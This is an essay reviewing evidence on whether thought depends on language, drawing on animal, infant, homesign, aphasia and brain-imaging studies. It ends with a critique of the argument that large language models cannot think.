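A test with four cups can help distinguish these possibilities, which lead to the same choice when there are only two cups. The experimenter hides one piece of food in the left-hand pair and another in the right-hand pair, then shows that one of the left-hand cups is empty. An animal that only avoids empty cups will treat the other three alike, but one that draws the inference will choose the remaining left-hand cup, the only one certain to contain food.

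### Where the actor thinks the toy is

*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) tested 56 infants. Each infant watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and later reach into that box again. Then, for some infants, the toy moved to a yellow box while a closed door blocked the actor's view. The actor then reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was. They apparently expected her to look in the green box, where she had left it.

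In another condition, the actor saw the toy move to the yellow box but missed its return to the green one. Infants looked longer if she reached into the green box, although the toy was there and she had always reached there before. So they were not simply expecting her to reach for the toy wherever it was, or to repeat what she had done.

The infants may still have been using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon note that to use this rule, infants would already need to keep track of what another person has seen. They prefer the explanation that infants understand beliefs, partly because infants in other experiments predicted where someone would search for a toy even though she had not seen it disappear and had to work out its location from clues.

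A later experiment makes their interpretation less convincing. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the actor with a newcomer who did not know where the toy had been. The 16-month-olds expected her to act on the first actor's belief. Understanding beliefs requires knowing that they belong to particular people, and these infants did not seem to know that.

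Attempts to repeat early findings on false belief in large samples have mostly used a related method, recording where toddlers look just *before* a person acts. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, co-written by two of the original researchers, tested 160 two-year-olds. Only about half looked to the right place even when the person's beliefs made no difference to what she would do. A test on which toddlers fail to predict ordinary actions can't reveal whether they understand false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a study by many laboratories, used an easier test of whether people look to different places depending on whether someone knows where an object is. It found this difference in 703 adults but not in 521 toddlers.

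These failures don't refute Onishi and Baillargeon, who measured how long infants looked *after* an action. But their experiment had only seven infants in each of its eight groups, and a large part of the case for its result was that other methods had supported it.

### The umbrella and the doll

Fodor's inner language would have to contain logical symbols from the start. *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues, 2018) looked for signs of such logic in infants of 12 and 19 months.

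The infants watched films in which two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one object, leaving only the object's top visible. The screen then dropped to reveal, say, the umbrella, so the doll had to be in the cup. In half the films, the cup contained an umbrella instead. The 19-month-olds looked at this impossible outcome for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds for the doll. The 12-month-olds averaged 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

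Infants might simply find it odd to see an umbrella twice in a row. The researchers therefore made films in which the *consistent* ending showed the same object twice and the inconsistent one showed two different objects. Both age groups again looked longer at the inconsistent ending. Infants' and adults' pupils also widened more at the moment they could work out what was in the cup than when they had already seen the object go in.

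This supports inference more strongly than a choice between two cups does, because the infants' eyes reacted when the evidence arrived, not only when the result was wrong. It doesn't establish that they thought in the form "A or B". People can keep track of an object that passes out of sight without reasoning about it, and an infant tracking both objects this way might match the hidden one to the cup as soon as the other appears. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues accept that the infants may have relied on such sophisticated object tracking rather than on language-like thoughts.

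One-year-olds also have some language. They have heard people talk every day of their lives and are starting to learn words. A philosopher who thinks thought depends on language could say that an infant's thinking and language are developing together, which is harder to say about a chimpanzee.

### Nine coins and a hundred-unit bill

Some deaf people grow up among hearing relatives who don't sign, and never meet other deaf people. To communicate with their families, they make up gestures that researchers call *homesign*. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. The four had paid jobs and hearing friends, but their gestures included no routine for counting.

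All four could recognise coins and bills and tell which were worth more, and three did better than chance on every money task, including judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit bill. But when they held up fingers to show how many things were on a card, they were always right for one, two or three things and right only 44 percent of the time for larger numbers, even with unlimited time. When they had to match the experimenter's number of chips or knocks, they were right 33 percent of the time for numbers above three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school were right 91 percent of the time and deaf users of American Sign Language 94 percent, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling can explain the difference.

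The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers for the number, and then stirred the objects, left them alone, or added or removed some. The homesigners gave the same gesture back on 97 percent of trials where the number had not changed, and on none where it had. They knew that a different number needed a different gesture, but had no reliable way to find the right one. They could have matched a row of poker chips by putting one chip beside each, but none of them did.

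Hearing speakers of some Amazonian languages that lack exact number words have similar trouble, but they live in cultures with little use for exact numbers, whereas the homesigners used money every day. This makes it more likely that the homesigners lacked something language provides, though Spaepen and colleagues allow that written numerals or a tally might provide it too. The gap may be narrower than Spaepen's results suggest. Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, gave counting and matching tasks to 30 deaf and 10 hearing people. A Columbia University account of the project reports that some adults who could not recite a list of numbers still gave the exact size of large sets in certain situations.

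### The fake cookies

In the late 1970s, Nicaragua began to bring deaf children together in a school in Managua, where they created a sign language. The first children's version had few signs for thinking or knowing. Later students learned the language from them and made it richer.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared adults and adolescents from these groups in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). Their task, as Scientific American describes it, used pictures so that it needed little language. Two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses the last picture, which shows the boy who left looking either under the bed or in the toy's new place. Signers of the richer language more often correctly chose the bed. Adults who had learned only the early version used few signs for mental states and generally failed. Pyers and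 Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed in that time also got better at understanding false beliefs.

Homesigners do even worse. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, showed people plates with one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose the plate with four, found that these cookies were fake, and then preferred the plate with two. They then predicted for money which plate a newcomer would choose. None of the four homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with four cookies. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that contained a key. Yet they could indicate what a person sitting opposite them saw, and remember how a scene had looked before it changed.

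Half of the eight unschooled Spanish speakers also failed the cookie test, and nobody would conclude from this that they don't know others can be mistaken. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, argues that failing such a test is poor evidence of a deficit when a person's everyday behavior suggests otherwise. Homesigners make sure they have someone's attention before gesturing, and repeat or change a gesture if the other person doesn't follow. Begby thinks they could not do this without a sense of what other people know. A critic could answer that noticing someone's ignorance is easier than predicting what she will do because of a false belief, and only the second was difficult for the homesigners.

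These results are awkward for Davidson whether or not the homesigners can think about false beliefs. If they can't, they still plainly have beliefs, since they changed their own choice when the cookies turned out to be fake, so one can have beliefs without having the concept of belief in any demanding sense. If they can and the test missed it, they don't need a full language to do so. Davidson's best reply is that homesigners do communicate. He never required a shared or complete language, only that a thinker interpret others, and a homesigner who watches his brother's gestures is doing that. But then Davidson has to explain how someone can interpret others well enough to be a thinker and still fail to predict that they will be fooled.

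### Ballard's question

Homesigners can't report in words what they think, but someone who learned a language late might remember thoughts from before they learned it. In *The Principles of Psychology*, James describes a deaf man named Ballard, who lost his hearing in infancy and communicated with his family through gestures. Ballard later wrote that as a boy, on rides with his father two or three years before he began to learn written language, he asked himself how the world had come into being. He remembered seeing a large tree stump, wondering whether the first man had come out of it, and rejecting the idea. He also remembered thinking about God. James took the case to show that a person can think without words.

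In section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether Ballard can be sure that he has correctly translated his wordless thought into words. He finds the memory strange, and doesn't know whether to call it false or what we can conclude from it about Ballard's past. We can't check Ballard's translation against the original, as we could an ordinary one, because all that remains of the thought is what he later wrote.

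One could object that people often describe their early childhood in words they learned later. A man may say that he was jealous of his brother at the age of two, before he knew the word "jealous". But his parents may remember that whenever their mother picked up his brother, he hit him. Nothing Ballard did as a boy would show that he was asking about the origin of the world rather than, say, gazing at the landscape in wonder. Even if his memory is accurate, he had been exchanging gestures with his family for years, so the case doesn't show that he could have had the thought without communicating with anyone.

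### Belief or something simpler

Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and was not involved in the chimpanzee experiments, said in Scientific American that he is agnostic about the content of the animals' thoughts. It is unclear how they could represent a proposition without language, and they may think mainly in pictures. A mental picture of a stone in one box could be enough to send a chimpanzee to the other.

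Philosophers who favour a simpler explanation can say that the chimpanzee has a state that records where food is likely to be and guides its hand, and that the infant has a state that links a person, an object and a place. These states can be accurate or inaccurate, and can change with the evidence, but the chimpanzee and the infant may be unable to use them for anything else. Nobody has shown that a chimpanzee can recombine the parts of its thoughts as freely as Evans required of a thinker. Success in one task is also weak evidence of success in others. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs, and found that they responded to signs of unreliability, but not selectively.

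The other side can point out that ordinary human belief involves little thinking about evidence. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* gives the example of someone who believes there are tomatoes in the pantry, looks, and finds none. She stops believing it without considering what her evidence is or how strong it is. If she still counts as having had a belief, a lack of such reflection is no reason to deny that a chimpanzee has beliefs. The chimpanzees also did more than she did, because they gave up a choice when they learned that the evidence for it was bad, without looking where the food was.

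The woman's belief has connections that the chimpanzee's may lack, since it can lead her to change her plans for supper, write a shopping list or suspect her son. But a state can have more or fewer of these connections, and the case for calling it a belief can likewise be stronger or weaker. The experiments make it reasonable to credit chimpanzees with beliefs about hidden food, though with narrower content than ours. To support a stronger claim, researchers could test whether a chimpanzee that has seen the stone uses what it learned for another purpose, such as fetching the stone later to crack a nut.

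## How much thinking do adults do without words, and what does language add?

Adults have words available whenever they think, so it is hard to know whether they need them. Neuroscientists can check whether the brain areas that handle language are active while people reason, and they can test people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review both kinds of evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They conclude that language is not necessary for any form of thought tested so far, and that having language does not guarantee being able to reason well.

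### Finding the language network

Researchers can locate a person's *language network* by scanning her brain with fMRI while she reads sentences and strings of made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". fMRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The language network is the set of areas that respond more strongly to the sentences, and in most people it lies in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. These areas respond when people listen, read, watch sign language, speak or write, so they do more than process sounds or letters. They also respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to those lists than to made-up words, which suggests that they handle both grammar and the meanings of words.

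Researchers locate the language network separately in each person because its exact position varies and other networks lie beside it. If they averaged everyone's scans first, one person's language area could overlap with another person's area for solving puzzles, and a single region would seem to do both.

After researchers locate a volunteer's language network, they measure its activity while she does other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it shows little or no activity when people do arithmetic, judge logical arguments, hold things in memory during a demanding task, read computer code, or work out what someone else believes. A *multiple demand network* in the frontal and parietal lobes responds to many of these tasks, and another network responds when people think about other minds.

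Scans alone can't prove that people do these things without language. fMRI is slow, so it could miss a very brief use of words. Fedorenko and colleagues have also responded to critics who argue that language is distributed throughout the brain, in which case someone might be using language while the language network is inactive. Evidence from aphasia helps with both problems because it depends on which language abilities a person has lost, regardless of where in the brain they were located.

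### Subtraction without sentences

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left hemisphere. They could still match most single words to pictures, but they had lost almost all their grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and one of the lion killing the man, they did no better than chance.

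Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 is not 13 − 59. The researchers gave the men subtractions and divisions in both orders, and calculations with brackets:

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions in both orders, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders, out of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Calculations with brackets, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

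The three men made many mistakes on problems with brackets, but only seven in total came from ignoring the brackets, as when someone works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right and gets 24 instead of 6. Asked for larger and larger numbers that were still below 3, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

Not everyone with aphasia calculates this well. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but was very poor at multiplication and division. One explanation is that many people remember multiplication tables as strings of words. But S.A. got all 36 answers right when he multiplied by 13, 15 and 18. Few people learn those tables by heart, so multiplication does not have to rely on remembered phrases.

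The men did these problems in written digits, which, like words, are public symbols that people learn from one another. S.A. understood every digit the researchers showed him, but only 76 percent of spoken number words. So he could calculate without using English. Whether he could calculate without *language* depends on whether we count arithmetical notation as a language. Frege's argument that people need symbols they can perceive would apply to digits as well as to words.

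### Other people's beliefs

No such notation exists for what other people think. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes how, in 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal tested S.A., a former police sergeant, on causes and beliefs. He saw a picture of a car that had hit a tree and had to choose the likely cause from an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. On a standard test of arranging pictures into a story, he scored at the 84th percentile.

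To test whether he understood false beliefs, the experimenters showed him a pillbox full of buttons. He had to indicate what someone else would think was in it and what was really in it. They had taught him to tell these questions apart using two cards, one with a thought bubble and the word "think" and the other with the word "really". He made some mistakes but did much better than chance. Another man with severe aphasia, M.R., got all five questions right.

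Some psychologists have suggested that children come to understand beliefs by mastering sentences that contain another sentence, such as "She thinks that the toy is under the bed." A patient, P.H., could no longer understand such sentences, yet he was almost perfect on tests of false belief. But he could still tell how much certainty words such as "know" and "think" imply. His case shows that adults don't need the grammar to reason about beliefs, but not that they could do it if they had never had the words.

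Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, had four men with severe aphasia play a computer game on a board of nine squares. The sender could see the target squares for his own token and the receiver's. The receiver couldn't, and the sender could only inform her by moving his token. Healthy senders often do this by moving to the receiver's target square, pausing there, and then moving to their own. The pause has no use except as a message. The four men paused in the same way, and they succeeded on 66 to 85 percent of rounds as senders and 79 to 83 percent as receivers, compared with the 3 to 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

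The four men's cases bear on Bar-On's objection that the intentions Grice's account requires are already very like language. The men apparently still had such intentions, or something close to them, when they could no longer put together a clause, so an adult can do what Grice described without grammar. Bar-On could answer that Grice's account has to work for creatures that have never had a language, and all four men had used one for decades.

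These studies involve very few people. The same person, S.A., took part in the tests of arithmetic, beliefs and communication, and in a study of logic published in 2026. In larger groups, people who have lost more language also tend to reason worse (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*). But a stroke that destroys a language area often damages neighbouring areas too, so we would expect this pattern even if reasoning didn't use language. A single person who has lost one ability and kept another is therefore better evidence than a group who have lost both, as long as the first ability is really gone.

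### Logic in the scanner

People who hold that we think in words might expect logic to need language even if other kinds of thinking don't, because it depends on "if", "not" and "or". Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* by scanning the brains of 29 adults, each of whom did some of the study's tasks.

In one task, people saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5 7 into 7 5 7, and had to discover the rule. The language network responded slightly more when they were looking for the rule than when they were applying it, but the effect was less than a quarter of the size of its response to sentences. In another task, people judged arguments. Some were easy, along these lines:

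If a block is big, it isn't yellow. This block is big. So it isn't yellow.

Others were harder:

If a block is big, it isn't yellow. This block is yellow. So it isn't big.

The language network was active throughout, as it has to be when people read sentences. Other areas were more active for the hard arguments than for the easy ones, but the language network was not. If people used the language network to make these deductions, we would expect it to be more active for the harder ones. The comparison could still miss a contribution that is the same for both kinds of argument, because subtracting one response from the other would cancel it out.

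Kean and colleagues also tested S.A., who was by then 78, and another man with severe aphasia, G.S., aged 50. S.A. discovered 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, about as many as healthy people their age. On puzzles with a missing pattern, they got 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages. Neither man took a test of pure deduction, because the arguments about blocks were in words they could no longer understand. The pattern puzzles require some elimination of wrong answers, but also require guessing a rule.

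The results of other recent experiments mostly agree. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025), people read pairs of sentences, and the language network responded less when the sentences described a cause and its effect than when they described unconnected events. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) linked deduction to the right frontal lobe, on the opposite side from most people's language network. But *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) reports that deaf people who had signed from birth used several language areas on the left while reasoning. One of those areas, the left inferior frontal gyrus, contains parts of both the language network and the multiple demand network, so activity there is hard to interpret.

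Reasoning with and without words can produce similar brain activity even if people do not reason in words. In *Seeing inferences* (2023), adults watched scenes that let them work out by elimination where something was. Their brain activity during the inference closely resembled that of people reasoning from sentences. The researchers suggest that both kinds of reasoning draw on a logical form that is not linguistic.

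The evidence from aphasia rules out one rival to Fodor's theory of mentalese, the idea that adults reason by assembling English sentences in their heads. Adams takes this evidence to support Fodor's theory, but it doesn't show that what adults use instead is like a sentence. As Kean and colleagues note, adults might build a mental model of the situation, something like a diagram, or apply a template learned from similar cases.

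### Language without full powers of reasoning

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that people can have good language but impaired thinking, which shouldn't happen if thinking consisted of using language. They point to Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability but, they say, leave language close to typical. They also cite schizophrenia, which can disrupt reasoning without disrupting grammar, and people who have trouble solving problems after a brain injury but still speak normally.

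Williams syndrome is a better example than Down syndrome, because many people with Down syndrome find grammar especially difficult. People with Williams syndrome often speak fluently but have great trouble with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks. They still have beliefs, make plans and understand much of what they talk about. These cases show that people can speak fluently and still have trouble with some kinds of reasoning. They don't show that anyone can speak a language without thinking at all, so they don't count against Davidson's claim that speaking depends on having beliefs.

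### What these adults learned while they had words

Everyone in these studies grew up with a language. S.A. spoke English into his forties, and he learned what money, blame and subtraction are partly by hearing people talk about them. So people might need language in childhood to develop abilities that they can later use without it.

Varley and colleagues accept this, allowing that number words may help children acquire concepts of number and that grammar might provide a template for other systems with a similar structure. Kean and colleagues say that their study does not address how children learn to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that language is needed even in childhood. In young children, the language network is already separate from the areas for reasoning, and deaf people who grow up without a language can still reason in complex ways. But scans have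 shown this separation only from about the age of four, when children have already been talking for years, and homesigners have trouble with exact number and with false belief.

The objection also defends Davidson's view. Kean and colleagues list him among those who hold that natural language is the medium of complex thought, but he claimed only that a thinker must interpret the speech of others. S.A. did that for more than forty years, and he was still interpreting other people's messages when he played the game with the tokens. The aphasia studies therefore refute only one of the views that make thought depend on language, the view that an adult needs sentences at the time of thinking.

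The linguist Noam Chomsky rejects the idea that language is for communication, according to The New York Times (2024). In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a direct reply to Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, Watumull (2024) argues that language is not really for anything, any more than art is, and that it "creates thoughts" instead of expressing them. Linguists of this school use "language" to mean an inner system that combines elements into structured expressions. They consider speech and signing secondary, as ways of getting these expressions out of the head.

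If they are right, aphasia might cut people off from words while leaving the inner system intact. Varley and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that arithmetic and grammar share a mechanism for handling structure, and that their patients had lost only the route from language to that mechanism. The scans are evidence against this, because the language network itself responds to grammatical structure but not to logic. Chomsky could say that the inner system is elsewhere in the brain. But then it still works in people who can no longer tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", and it is hard to see how it differs from Fodor's mentalese. Such a system would not support the language-first view, which is about public languages.

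Chomsky has also argued that language is badly designed for communication because so many sentences are ambiguous. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a greater problem for his view, since our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us. In conversation, context usually makes clear what a speaker means, so languages can reuse short words instead of having a long one for every meaning. This is a good answer, but even if the needs of communication shaped language, people could still use it to think, just as they count on fingers that evolved for grasping.

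### What people report when a beeper sounds

Many people are sure that they think in words. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tested this by giving people a beeper that went off at random through the day. At each beep they noted what had been going through their mind at that instant, and he later interviewed them about it in detail. In his small early studies, everyone reported some inner speech. One person reported it at 7 percent of beeps, another at 80 percent, and most at more than half.

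In a later study of 30 students, published in 2008, Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey found inner speech in only about a quarter of the samples and visual images in about a third. In 22 percent, the students reported what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolized thinking*, a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. One of his examples is a woman who was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She said she had no words in mind and did not picture the friend or either vehicle, but she was sure what she had been wondering.

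Her thought was plainly propositional, since "his car or his truck" contains an "or". If her report is accurate, she consciously thought a whole proposition without words. Tip-of-the-tongue experiences could not show that. But we have only her report, and she might have had a fragment of speech or a faint image and forgotten it by the time she wrote her note. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has suggested that people in this situation may unknowingly infer what they must have been thinking from what they were doing. Even if her report is accurate, it is evidence only about someone who already speaks a language.

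It is also unclear how much inner speech contributes to thinking when it occurs. It might be the thinking itself, or a running commentary on thinking that goes on elsewhere. Carruthers compares it with visual imagery. If someone asks you what shape is enclosed in a capital A, you will probably find the answer, a triangle, by picturing the letter. He thinks inner sentences could help in much the same way.

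### A toy in the corner

Carruthers made this into a definite proposal in 2002. He thought the mind contains many separate systems, each dealing with its own subject, such as the shape of a space, the colours of things or the relations between people. These systems cannot easily combine their results, but language can, because we can talk about any of these subjects in the same sentence. So in his view people combine information from different systems by forming sentences, mostly unconsciously.

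His main evidence came from experiments in a small rectangular room with three white walls and one blue one. An experimenter hides a toy in a corner. The person closes her eyes, turns round until she has lost her bearings, and then looks for the toy. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, since both have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. She can tell them apart only by using the blue wall.

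Toddlers search both corners about equally often, as rats do in a similar box, though they can see the blue wall. Adults go straight to the correct corner. But when Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson had adults repeat a recording aloud while listening to it, the adults searched like toddlers. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm still found the toy. The researchers concluded in 1999 that repeating speech had stopped people from forming a thought such as "It's to the left of the blue wall."

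Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the experiment in 2008 and got the same result only when people did not know in advance what they would have to do. With clear instructions, people used the blue wall even while repeating speech. A wordless spatial task interfered at least as much as repeating speech, and in a larger room neither made a difference. This suggests that repeating speech is simply distracting. Kean and colleagues add that experiments of this kind need an equally hard wordless task for comparison, and that repeating what one hears mainly occupies the brain areas for hearing and producing speech, which are distinct from the language network.

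Fish and monkeys can also learn to combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall. Carruthers said his claim was only about how human minds happen to work, so another species that combines the two without sentences does not refute it. But it makes his proposal less attractive, because if our ancestors could already do this, it is not obvious why we would have come to need sentences for it. Fedorenko and colleagues also count evidence from aphasia against him, since people with severe language loss can still find their way around and make judgements that draw on several kinds of knowledge.

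### Spools and balloons

The best evidence that words make a kind of thinking possible concerns exact numbers. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no number words in the usual sense. When researchers laid out one spool of thread, then two, then more, speakers used a particular word only for a single spool. But when they started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, some speakers used that same word for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few".

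In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã adults made mistakes when they tried to match more than about three objects. Michael Frank, working with Fedorenko, Gibson and the linguist Daniel Everett, tested them again in 2008 by asking them to put down one balloon for each spool of thread. They did this almost without error when the spools stayed in view. When the researchers hid the spools, or dropped them one by one into a can, the answers were only approximate, with larger errors for larger numbers of spools. So the Pirahã understood what it means for two sets to match exactly, but had no way to remember exactly how many things they had seen.

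Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors even with the objects in view. They suggested that the people in the 2008 study had done better because Madora had once tried to teach number words in their village. If so, words might matter even more than Frank thought.

In a later experiment by Frank, Fedorenko and others, English speakers who had to repeat speech while doing these tasks made the same kind of mistakes as the Pirahã. They made fewer mistakes when the distracting task was nonverbal, even though the researchers had matched the two distracting tasks for difficulty. This addresses one of the objections to the blue wall experiments. It also suggests that English speakers see exact quantities the same way the Pirahã do, but have number words to keep track of them and lose that advantage when they can't use the words.

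These results can be reconciled with the three men who could calculate without much language, because the men still had digits. Fedorenko and colleagues similarly note that we can reduce nine objects to the word "nine", or just as well to the symbol "9". Exact arithmetic apparently needs *some* system of learned symbols, and number words are the one most people learn first. This does not imply that other thoughts need symbols, since the belief that there are about nine spools is as much a propositional thought as the belief that there are exactly nine.

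### Holding a thought still

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez claims that language adds something more general. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he argues that animals and infants can have beliefs and act for reasons, but that only creatures with a language can think *about* thoughts. Suppose the woman with the bookshelf asks herself whether the loose bracket is a good reason to believe that the shelf will fall. She is no longer thinking only about brackets and shelves. She is considering two thoughts and how one supports the other. His argument runs roughly as follows:

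1. To think about a thought, a person must be able to hold it in mind as an object of attention.
2. She can do this only if something that she is conscious of represents the thought.
3. To show how one thought follows from another, the representation must display the thought's structure.
4. Images and maps do not display this structure, and sentences of mentalese, if they exist, are not conscious.
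5. So she needs sentences of a public language.

Bermúdez concludes that creatures without language can't attribute beliefs to others or reason logically in the full sense. To explain their apparent logic, he suggests that a chimpanzee that finds one cup empty may represent absence as a condition opposed to presence, as cold is to hot, rather than think that it is *not* the case that food is there. It may also have learned that when food is absent from one place, it is present in the other.

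His view resembles Frege's 1882 remark that symbols give us something fixed to return to when our memories fade. The view is most convincing for long or difficult reasoning. Few people could check a proof without writing it down or at least saying the steps to themselves, because they need to return to a step and ask whether it follows.

Bermúdez's argument is less convincing for beliefs. To expect a boy to look for his toy under the bed, we have to think about the boy, the toy, the bed and where he thinks the toy is. It isn't obvious that we must also have in mind a sentence stating his belief. S.A. and M.R. could work out what someone would wrongly expect to find in a box, though they could no longer construct such a sentence. Bermúdez might reply that the cards with "think" and "really" gave them public symbols to work with. But a card with a thought bubble has none of the structure his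 argument requires, since the card is the same whatever the other person believes.

The claim that only sentences display structure is also doubtful. After G.S. had discovered some of the rules in the logic study, the researchers asked him to show those rules on paper. He could not have written "Reverse the order of the numbers", but he drew diagrams that recorded the rules clearly enough for someone else to understand.

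## Does the separation of language from thought in the brain show that language models cannot think?

S.A. could still do subtraction after he could no longer tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, used findings like this one against the AI industry. His essay "Large language mistake" appeared in The Verge, a technology magazine, and relied heavily on the review by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, quotes its main claims, which make up roughly this argument:

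1. Human thinking is largely independent of language.
2. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are models of language.
3. So making them better models of language will not make them think.

Riley based the second claim on the fact that these systems learn to predict text, as an extract in beSpacific's *Large language mistake* shows.

Riley stated his conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. He wrote that we have "little reason to believe" that better models of language will match human intelligence, which leaves open the possibility that they will. But he also wrote that language models only imitate the way we communicate, and don't think or reason, "no matter how many data centers we build". In a follow-up quoted in rollofthedice2's *The Larger Language Mistake*, he claimed only that more linguistic data would not be enough to produce omniscient robots. Someone who believes that language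 models think could agree with that.

### The essay in court

On 2 December 2025 a federal judge in Michigan, F. Kay Behm, quoted the strong version of the argument. Michael Jarrus and his mother, who had no lawyer, had filed a document that ChatGPT helped to write. The cases it cited were real, but it misdescribed what the courts had decided. Behm fined them $300 each for three such citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reprints much of the order. Behm wrote that a language model "does not reason in the way a litigant must", and cited Riley's sentence about imitating communication. On this view, ChatGPT was "just piecing together a plausible-looking sentence" rather than misjudging how far a precedent could stretch. The Verge congratulated Riley in *Large language mistake, legal edition*.

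The fines did not depend on any of this, because people who file a document in court are responsible for checking it. The Jarruses would have been just as responsible if another person had written it. A false description of a case doesn't show that its author can't reason, since lawyers who can reason also overstate their precedents. Finding out why ChatGPT made the mistake would require studying ChatGPT, not scanning the brains of people reading sentences.

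### From brains to models

To get from his two premises to his conclusion, Riley also needs an assumption that connects human brains with language models. There are two obvious candidates.

One assumption behind the argument that language models cannot think is that a model of language can do only what the brain's language network does. But in the brain, other regions can handle arithmetic, whereas a language model has to predict text that people wrote using their whole brains, including sums, alibis, recipes and proofs. Training adjusts the model when it gets a sum wrong, just as it does when the model gets a verb wrong. So training may give the model abilities that the human language network lacks.

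Riley writes that if we take away a person's ability to speak, she can still think, but if we take language away from a language model, nothing is left. As rollofthedice2 replies, nothing is left of a brain without neural activity either. Riley's comparison also ignores the difference between what a system learned from and what it uses afterwards. S.A. lost his language after using it for forty years. To do the same to a model, we would have to train it first, then disable the parts that handle language and see whether it could still reason.

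Researchers have apparently done something similar. 虎嗅网's *MIT脑科学研究证实逻辑推理不依赖语言，思维与语言可分离* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that disabling a trained model's language units did not affect its reasoning about physical things, and that disabling its reasoning units did not make it less fluent. The article agrees with Riley, on the grounds that models learn language before reasoning, whereas infants do the reverse. But if the experiment is right, some models separate language from reasoning much as the brain does, so Riley can't use the separation in the brain to show that models have only language.

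People can learn things from language that they could also know without it, so the other possible assumption, that nobody can acquire an ability from language unless it depends on language, is false of them. For example, someone can learn the way to the station from directions, even though it's possible to know the way without ever having heard any. Aphasia shows that adults can reason without language, but not that a system couldn't learn to reason from what people have written. rollofthedice2 makes a similar point by distinguishing separation in the brain from separation in information. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves say that language reflects human thought, and a sufficiently powerful learner might be able to infer the thought from the language.

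Riley replied that much human knowledge is never written down. His example, which comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowing how to ride a bicycle. According to rollofthedice2, a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. That is true, but the reader probably still couldn't ride one. Riley is right that text is a poor source of some skills. But a skill isn't a propositional thought, and people write down many propositional thoughts.

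### Guessing the next word

In an earlier order, which *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025) quotes, the same judge called chatbots "word guessers" that have no way of knowing whether a sentence is true. Many people reason this way without mentioning the brain. They commit the redescription fallacy by concluding that, because developers trained a model to predict words, predicting words is all it does. Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring those who left more descendants, but "leaving descendants" is a poor description of what an accountant does.

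A language model could predict the text after "4,817 × 362 =" in three ways. It might remember the answer from training, though it can't have seen most problems of that length. It might have learned that the answer should have seven digits and end in 4, and guess the rest. Or it might multiply and get 1,743,754. Training favours whatever gives the right answer, so we can't tell from the training goal which method the model learned.

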